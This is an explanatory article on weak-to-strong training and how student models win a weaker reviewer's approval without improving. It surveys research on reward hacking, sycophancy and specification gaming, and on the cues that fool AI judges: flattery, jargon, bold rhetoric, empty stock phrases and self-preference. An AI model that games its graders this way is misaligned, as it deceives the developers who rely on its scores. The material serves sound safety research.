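# Weak-to-strong training in which a student model learns to please its reviewer instead of improving its answers

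## What does it mean to win approval without improving?

Weak-to-strong training means training an AI model, the student, on the judgments of a reviewer that is less capable than the student, or soon will be. The reviewer may be a person, a smaller model, or a program that has learned to predict human ratings. Developers use this method when they have no better judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any human could check reliably. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the next one in training.

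Training of this kind increases approval, which is the score or verdict the reviewer gives. Developers care about true quality, which is how good the answer is by their own standard, whether or not the reviewer can see it. A student can raise its approval by giving better answers, but it can also do so by giving answers this particular reviewer tends to like, even when the reviewer is wrong to like them. Approval-seeking is behaviour that raises approval without raising true quality, whatever its cause inside the model.

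### Two students with the same marks

Suppose a student model answers 100 maths problems, a weaker model marks each answer right or wrong, and the student is trained only on those marks. At the start, the student gets 60 problems right. The reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers. It also accepts 20% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate), because it cannot always follow the working. It therefore accepts 54 + 8 = 62 answers in total. Suppose we then train two copies of the student until the reviewer accepts 76 answers from each.

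| | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 54 | 8 of 40 | 62 |
| Accurate student | 80 | 72 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
| Persuasive student | 60 | 54 | 22 of 40 | 76 |

The accurate student has learned some mathematics. The persuasive student solves exactly as many problems as before, but it writes up its failed solutions so convincingly that the reviewer passes 55% of them. Nobody can tell the two students apart from the totals alone. Doing so requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer or check that does not depend on the reviewer, such as an answer key.

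The numbers above are invented, but this has happened in real experiments. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a hard American school competition, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The judge's scores kept rising while the student's accuracy peaked and then fell. The persuasion need not be subtle. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a student that increasingly claimed its answers met the judge's rubric (a written list of criteria), even when the requested derivation was missing. The judge could give such answers high scores.

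### Where the marks come from

Modern language models first learn from a vast body of text, and developers then train them further. The simpler method is fine-tuning on labels, in which developers supply inputs with the outputs they want and change the model's internal weights to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The student's policy is its way of responding, a set of probabilities over possible answers to each prompt.

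The score can come from several places, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a number. The student then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the student's earlier policy)

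where β sets how heavily training penalises drift. The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from.

A language-model judge needs no ratings of its own. It reads the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a verdict. Kenton and colleagues ran their judge eight times on each answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. Judges cost less than people but have their own blind spots. Answer checkers and software tests come closest to ground truth, but they are narrow. For example, a checker that looks only at the final number gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented working. All of these methods reduce an answer to one number, and as Wang and colleagues point out, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

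### Copying labels and winning verdicts

A student can go wrong by either of two routes, depending on what the reviewer does.

In the label route, the reviewer answers the problems, and developers fine-tune the student to reproduce those answers. The reviewer never sees the student's work, so approval here means only that the student agrees with the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that a student trained this way could learn to imitate the reviewer, errors included. If the reviewer is wrong on 30 problems out of 100, a student that imitates it perfectly will be wrong on the same 30, including any it could have solved unaided. Developers hope that a strong student already has the relevant ability and that the labels only need to draw it out. In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, students did usually outperform their reviewers, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization.

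When a student model is trained on a reviewer's verdicts, the student writes the answers and the reviewer's reaction is the reward. The student can earn that reward without learning how the reviewer would have solved the problem. Training makes any feature that earns better verdicts more common, including surface cues, which are features such as length, tone or a stock phrase that change approval without changing true quality.

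A student that copies its reviewer perfectly is as accurate as the reviewer. A student trained on the reviewer's verdicts can become less accurate than the reviewer, because the student's own output determines which of the reviewer's errors affect its training. A reviewer that passes 20% of ordinary wrong answers may pass nearly all wrong answers of some particular kind, and a student that learns to write that kind can end up less accurate than when it started.

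The routes can also occur in sequence. A reward model trained on human labels may copy the labellers' mistakes. A student trained on that reward model's scores can then exploit both those mistakes and any the reward model has added.

### Performance gap recovered

To say how far a student got with a weak reviewer, researchers need something to compare it with. Burns and colleagues use three measurements: the weak supervisor's own performance, the performance of the strong student after training on weak labels, and a ceiling, which is the performance of the same strong model after training on ground truth. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance that the student covers:

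PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A value of 1 means the student learned as well from the weak labels as it would have from correct ones. A value of 0 means it does no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means it does worse.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same formula with a different starting point. Plain training against their judge reached a peak accuracy of 72.63%. Adding a critic, which argues to the judge that the student's solution is wrong, raised the peak to 74.74%. Training on the answer key reached 77.30%. The critic therefore recovered

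(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the gap, which in this case is about two percentage points of accuracy. The choice of baseline does a lot of work here. The judge, when set to solve the problems itself, got 66.70% right. With that figure as the weak performance, which is closer to the original definition, training with the critic recovers about 76% of the gap and plain training against the judge about 56%. All these are peaks, moreover, and a developer without an answer key would not know when the peak had come.

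### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he remarked about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

Taken literally, this is a claim about the measure. It leaves open what happens to the thing measured, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the answer varies. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy; for a student, M is approval, G is true quality and ξ is whatever the reviewer gets wrong. They then ask what G looks like among cases where M exceeds a higher and higher threshold m. If G and ξ both follow bell curves, are independent, and G varies more, then average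 quality above a high threshold is roughly

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If quality has a variance of 3 and the discrepancy between mark and quality has a variance of 1, three quarters of a very high mark is real quality on average. Quality keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between mark and quality among the top cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. In another of their examples, very large discrepancies are much more common than very high quality and tend to occur where quality is low, so selecting for high marks drives quality to its minimum. Their mathematics describes selection from a fixed pool of cases, whereas a student in training changes the pool, so it shows what can happen but doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

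Reward hacking is the machine-learning name for the harmful case. Loosely, it means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how reward is assigned instead of doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

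J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe in this sense, because a plan that scores higher on that reward is never worse for the house. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would rather have the two rooms.

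Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or the two rank every policy identically. Almost any imperfect reviewer is therefore hackable. They add that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because training may never come across the policies on which the rewards disagree.

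Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that definition too restrictive to be useful and offer another. A reasonable stand-in for the true reward must correlate with it on the behaviour of some starting policy, and hacking occurs when training on the stand-in makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In one of their cases, a traffic simulator, the stand-in is average speed and the true aim is short journeys. The trained cars block the motorway on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway flowing freely but means the drivers behind them never arrive.

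Whether the persuasive student has hacked its reviewer depends on the definition. Suppose the accurate student, partway through training, has 70 right answers and 69 marks, while the persuasive student has 60 right answers and 76 marks. The reviewer ranks the less accurate student higher, so marks and correctness form a hackable pair. By the test of Laidlaw and colleagues, the persuasive student has not hacked the reviewer, because it still gets 60 problems right, as it did at the start. Kenton and colleagues look for a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, and by that criterion the student has hacked the reviewer. It also counts as approval-seeking, because it gained 14 marks without getting any more problems right. That seems the right result for judging a training method, since the developers wanted better answers and did not get them.

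### Sycophancy, specification gaming and ordinary error

Wang and colleagues list specification gaming among the near-synonyms of reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Much of it involves no reviewer. In one of their examples, a robot arm rewarded for the height of the bottom face of a red block flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Another example is exactly approval-seeking, because a simulated hand trained on human judgments of whether it had grasped an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. A program that rewrites the tests meant to check its code also games the specification, but it does so by bypassing the review, not by winning a reviewer's approval.

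Sycophancy is narrower in a different way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and in those cases training can reward flattery. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter test with three conditions: the user signals a belief, preference or self-image; the answer shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer less honest or rigorous. The persuasive maths student doesn't meet the first condition, because no user has expressed a view about the problem. So a model can seek approval without being sycophantic. The reverse is also possible, since a model may keep flattering users even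 when its reviewer marks it down for doing so.

Neither word specifies what happens inside the model. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that the internal activity of an ordinary instruction-tuned model resembled conflict avoidance more closely than approval-seeking. That finding concerns mechanism, so flattery would still belong in the category used here if it raised approval without changing quality. Calling a model reward-seeking is a stronger claim, because it means that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

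Approval-seeking also has to be distinguished from ordinary error. In the maths example, the reviewer approved eight wrong answers before any training, simply because both the student and the reviewer make mistakes. The evidence of approval-seeking is that this number rose to 22 with no increase in right answers. A single wrong answer that the reviewer approves isn't enough to show it, and a wrong answer that the reviewer rejects is just a mistake.

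A new writing style also doesn't show that a student has won approval without improving, because a change of style is harmless when true quality rises too. If the accurate student had also started numbering its steps, its 80 right answers would still be right. Similarly, Li and colleagues don't count politeness or a friendly tone by itself as sycophancy.

Mixed cases are harder because the gain in marks has to be divided between better answers and a more lenient reviewer. Suppose a student finishes with 70 right answers and 76 marks. At the reviewer's original error rates, 70 right answers would have earned 69 marks, so seven of the 14 new marks reflect better mathematics. The other seven come from wrong answers that the reviewer would once have rejected, since it now passes 13 of the student's 30 wrong answers instead of six.

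## Which surface cues do reviewers reward?

The persuasive student in the maths example earned marks by writing up its wrong answers more convincingly. Reviewers differ in what convinces them, and researchers can measure this before any student trains against a particular reviewer. They change one feature of an answer while trying to keep the content the same, then check whether the reviewer's verdict changes.

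### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four reward models, three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and people. For each cue, a language model rewrote 100 answers to add padding, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, or vague generalities. Rewriting by a model leaves traces, so the model then rewrote each result to remove the cue, and reviewers compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

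The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version in 60.1%. People chose the lists about as often. On the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, mostly because they favoured jargon and vague claims that people did not.

Language-model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Although their overall rate was similar to people's, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs.

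### Confident claims

Self-praise is harder to isolate, and the closest test varied how boldly scientific papers present their own work. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 anonymised submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, spread evenly across six bands of human rating. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, once in each direction, with instructions to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Further versions combined all six dimensions or went through several rounds of rewriting. Five AI reviewers scored the resulting 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals, on a scale that runs up to 10.

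| What the rewriter changed | Average change when stronger | Average change when weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Cautious claims about novelty or scope lowered a paper's marks more than bold claims raised them, and fancy vocabulary made almost no difference. The share of reviews giving at least a 6, the mark for an acceptable paper, was 13 percentage points higher when a paper stressed its evidence than when it played the evidence down. Changing how a paper described its evidence and novelty affected the marks for soundness and contribution more than the mark for presentation, so the reviewers were apparently treating tone as a sign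 of scientific merit.

Stricter instructions did not help much. They required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between the two evidence versions widened from 0.46 to 0.72. Li, Wang and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity across individual reviewers.

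More specific instructions can make a judge harder to fool. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers designed to score well on a rubric criterion while violating its intent. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of these attempts fooled the judge. With rubrics edited to address known failures, for example by adding clauses that name what not to reward, 36.0% did. The judge was the same in both cases, so these biases come partly from its instructions.

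Bold rhetoric doesn't reliably raise a paper's score. Claude Sonnet 5 gave most rewritten papers lower scores, whether the rewrite made the rhetoric stronger or weaker. Strengthening all six rhetorical dimensions at once raised scores by 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Showing the rewriter a review of its draft raised scores no more than asking it to rewrite the paper again.

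The experiment has two weaknesses. The rewriters could rework tables and captions, and automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and code, so some rewrites may have made real evidence easier to find. No human reviewers read the rewritten papers, so the results don't show whether people would have been harder to sway.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues began investigating this after a training run collapsed into stock phrases that its judge kept marking as correct (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response was right. The response was one of ten strings that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."

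Averaged over the ten strings and five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The commercial models accepted fewer on average (14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1), but they did badly in some cases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in a high-school maths set.

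An ordinary accuracy check would not have shown that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty strings as correct, because it agreed closely with human markers on normal answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6% of the empty strings, so greater size did not prevent the problem. When the question was removed from the prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, the larger model's acceptance rate on grade-school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because the judge had been solving the problem itself and then marking its own solution.

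This fault is easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty strings. All the judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its error rates may not hold for newer models.

### Judges that favour their own answers

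Resemblance to the reviewer's own answers is the cue that matters most for weak-to-strong training. When one generation of a model judges the next, the two are likely to share habits of style and some mistakes.

The simplest case is self-preference, in which a judge rates its own output above equally good work by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to favour their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own work, self-preference rose and fell roughly to match. On one of two datasets, swapping the labels naming each summary's author reversed the preference of both GPT models. This suggested that the judges favoured the summaries because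 they recognised them.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with checkable answers. They found that better answers explained most of strong models' self-preference. But when strong models were wrong, they were more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answers.

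Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for the same bias in judges that check one criterion at a time. They took criteria that an answer had objectively failed and calculated

how often the judge passes its own failures / how often it passes unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. When the criteria were software tests, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear bias. GPT-5 still got 97% of all its verdicts right, so its ratio of 20 describes rare mistakes. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. On medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges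 would have, after allowing for its general leniency, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more.

Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups but fell to zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was only 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explained much of its apparent bias.

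Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival, and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over the rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference remained after they subtracted the votes for these substitutes. The original finding about summaries did not hold, because GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

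Some judges still favoured their own answers. On competition maths, Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for a substitute. Roytburg and colleagues did not test GPT-5. Their result is reasonably consistent with the ratios near 1 that many judges had on simple instructions. Self-preference looks like a serious problem in particular judges, but much of what earlier work measured as self-preference was probably difficulty in judging hard questions.

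### Relatives and lookalikes

A student can resemble its judge without being the same model, so choosing a different model as judge may not avoid the problem. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a student because the student learned from a model related to that judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had those larger models compare the resulting students.

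Their score compares two judges' opinions of the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average. The score is the mean of this excess for both judges and their students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between judge and writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
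|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so leakage is common but not universal. The judges were about as accurate as guessing when they tried to identify their own students' work. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did differ recognisably. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had a similar effect.

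These scores can't be checked against an answer key. The two judges disagree, each in favour of its own student, and some of that disagreement could reflect reasonable differences in taste. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) could check correctness, and they measured how alike models are by comparing their mistakes instead of their style.

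Their measure of similarity asks how much more often two models agree on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy alone would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models give the right option average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and each question has five options. They would agree by chance with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × ¼ = 0.35. If they actually agree with probability 0.61, their similarity is (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.4. Agreeing on a wrong option raises the similarity, while picking two different wrong options counts as disagreement.

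Goel and colleagues gave a large set of models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% versus 41%).

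Across all nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was 0.84. Much of that could reflect real quality, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable themselves. After controlling for each model's multiple-choice accuracy, the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy leaves unexplained. The control is imperfect, since a model may be better at free-text answers than its multiple-choice score suggests. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment, so it will tend to accept an answer containing a mistake it would make itself.

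This kind of resemblance may be getting harder to avoid, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

### When is a cue evidence of quality?

A reviewer who cannot fully check an answer has to rely on clues such as length. A proof may be longer because it includes a necessary step or because it is padded. Length is useful evidence where longer answers usually contain more, but it becomes a bias when the reviewer rewards padding. Even among ordinary answers, length can be a poor guide. Roy and colleagues give it as an example of a criterion that may distinguish between the answers in many pairs but match people's preference only about half the time.

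Lists are a different case because people like them too. If developers care about readability, a clear list can make an answer better, though it doesn't make a calculation more correct. There is much less reason to reward jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly, and people did not share that preference when the content was the same. Researchers can also adjust for style statistically, but rewriting the same answer in a different style is a more direct test.

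If a reviewer is right about most questions, an answer that resembles its own is also more likely to be correct. But on the questions the reviewer gets wrong, every correct answer differs from the reviewer's. A stronger student has the most to contribute on those questions, and a reviewer's preference for answers that resemble its own counts against the student there.

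## Why does training find the reviewer's weak points?

Training makes any feature that earns higher scores more common in the student model's answers, even if the student can't identify which cues its reviewer rewards. How fast a feature spreads depends on how much the reviewer rewards it and how often the student already produces it.

### The covariance rule

Suppose the reviewer's approval of an answer is

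r = q + b·s

where q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is 1 if the answer contains a certain surface cue and 0 if it doesn't, and b is what the cue is worth to the reviewer compared with being right. With b = 0.3, a wrong answer that contains the cue scores 0.3, and a right answer without it scores 1.

The policy that best balances approval against the drift penalty, whose weight is β, has a known form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealised version of reinforcement learning. It gives each answer y the probability

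π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(λ·r(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting policy, λ is 1/β, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the student has not changed. As λ rises, the penalty matters less and high-scoring answers take a larger share.

Now take any feature f of an answer, such as its length or its correctness, and ask how the average of f changes as λ rises. Differentiating log π(y) with respect to λ gives r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the student's current average score. (The r̄ comes from Z, because the derivative of log Z is the average score.) An answer's probability therefore grows at a rate proportional to how far it scores above average. Summing over all answers gives

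rate of change of average f = average of f × (r − r̄) = Cov(f, r)

The covariance Cov(f, r) is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to score higher. The rule has the same form as the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait spreads when it correlates with having more offspring. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in reinforcement learning.

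Take b = 0.3 again, and suppose that half of the student's answers contain the cue, that 2% are right, and that the cue is equally common in right and wrong answers. Because q and s are independent, each one's covariance with approval depends only on its own variance:

- average quality rises at the rate Var(q) = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196
- the cue's frequency rises at the rate b × Var(s) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

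The cue spreads almost four times as fast as correctness, although the reviewer gives correctness more than three times as much weight. This happens because right answers are so rare that training has few to select. If half the answers were right, correctness would spread at a rate of 0.25, much faster than the cue.

Both rates change as training goes on. In this example the formula can be solved exactly:

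| λ | Right answers | Answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 81.8% |

The student learns the cue before the mathematics. If a developer stopped at λ = 1, the student's style would have changed more than its accuracy, but its accuracy would not have fallen.

For quality to fall, the cue has to trade off against it. In general Cov(q, r) = Var(q) + b × Cov(q, s), and for yes-or-no features this works out as

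rate of change of quality = Var(q) × [1 − b × (cue rate in wrong answers − cue rate in right answers)]

The bracket is negative only if b times the difference in cue rates exceeds 1. With b = 0.3 that can't happen, since the difference is at most 1. With b = 2 it happens when the cue's rate in wrong answers exceeds its rate in right ones by more than 50 percentage points. For instance, if 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones contain the cue, the bracket is −0.2.

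b is the amount a cue adds to the reviewer's score divided by the amount a right answer adds, so it can be large even when the cue adds little. A reviewer that can hardly follow the answers might add 0.1 to the score for a right answer and 0.2 for a confident tone, which makes b equal to 2. Weak reviewers are dangerous partly because they give correctness so little weight that a modest bias can outweigh it.

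### Overoptimization curves

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of quality well before language-model judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used these ratings to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a student against each smaller model.

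They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the student writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite, so nothing inside the student changes. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gain in true quality followed

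best-of-n: d × (A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (A − B·log d)

A sets how steeply quality climbs at first, and B sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = A/B − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

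Gao and colleagues think that quality fell because the student moved towards answers unlike those the small reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. In the terms used above, the covariance between cue and quality starts out positive and changes sign as the student pushes the cue further. Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would not explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score, which is the benign case of Goodhart's law.

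Smaller reward models, which correspond to weaker reviewers, had a larger B, so they held up worse under pressure. A student with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller student did. Quality peaked at nearly the same distance for both. That is mildly reassuring about strong students, although it rests on two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Penalising drift did not help, since it made the student stop earlier on the same curve.

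*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment to see how the height of the peak, which is the best achievable quality, depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of true quality and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. This growth is very slow, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √log by only 1.41.

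### Scoring answers in groups

The exponential formula describes the result of an ideal training run. A real run is limited to the answers the student happens to write, and how it scores them affects which features become more common.

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the reviewer scores each one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

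Suppose the reviewer gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and accepts a share a of the eight. The average score is a. The variance, with the usual division by seven instead of eight, is 8a(1 − a)/7. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

(1 − a) / √(8a(1 − a)/7) = √(7(1 − a) / (8a))

If the reviewer accepts one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of them gets 0.54. A lucky acceptance on a hard prompt therefore counts more than four times as much as one on an easy prompt. If the reviewer accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt.

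GRPO makes the problem in the earlier example worse. When 2% of answers are right, about 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). In those groups, only the cue separates the scores. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels b. If four of the eight answers contain the cue, each of the four gets an advantage of 0.94 whether the cue adds 0.3 or 0.03 to the score. Unless random variation in the scores hides the cue's effect, GRPO strongly reinforces even a small bias on problems the student cannot solve.

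### Which loophole comes first?

An auditor can list the worthless answers that a judge accepts, but a list of that kind doesn't show which of them a student will learn to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it depends on the student as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the student produces it and the judge then accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as

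exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

where propensity is the share of the student's answers that follow the pattern before training starts. Exposure is the number of times per step that the pattern can be expected to earn a reward.

One of their runs shows how the two factors can pull apart. The judge accepted an unsupported claim that the answer follows from certain theorems on 90% of problems, and a boast about having used advanced algorithms on 61%. The student wrote the boast in 2.13% of its answers and the claim about theorems in 0.59%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

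- boast: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- theorems: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

The judge was weaker against the claim about theorems, but the student learned to exploit the boast first.

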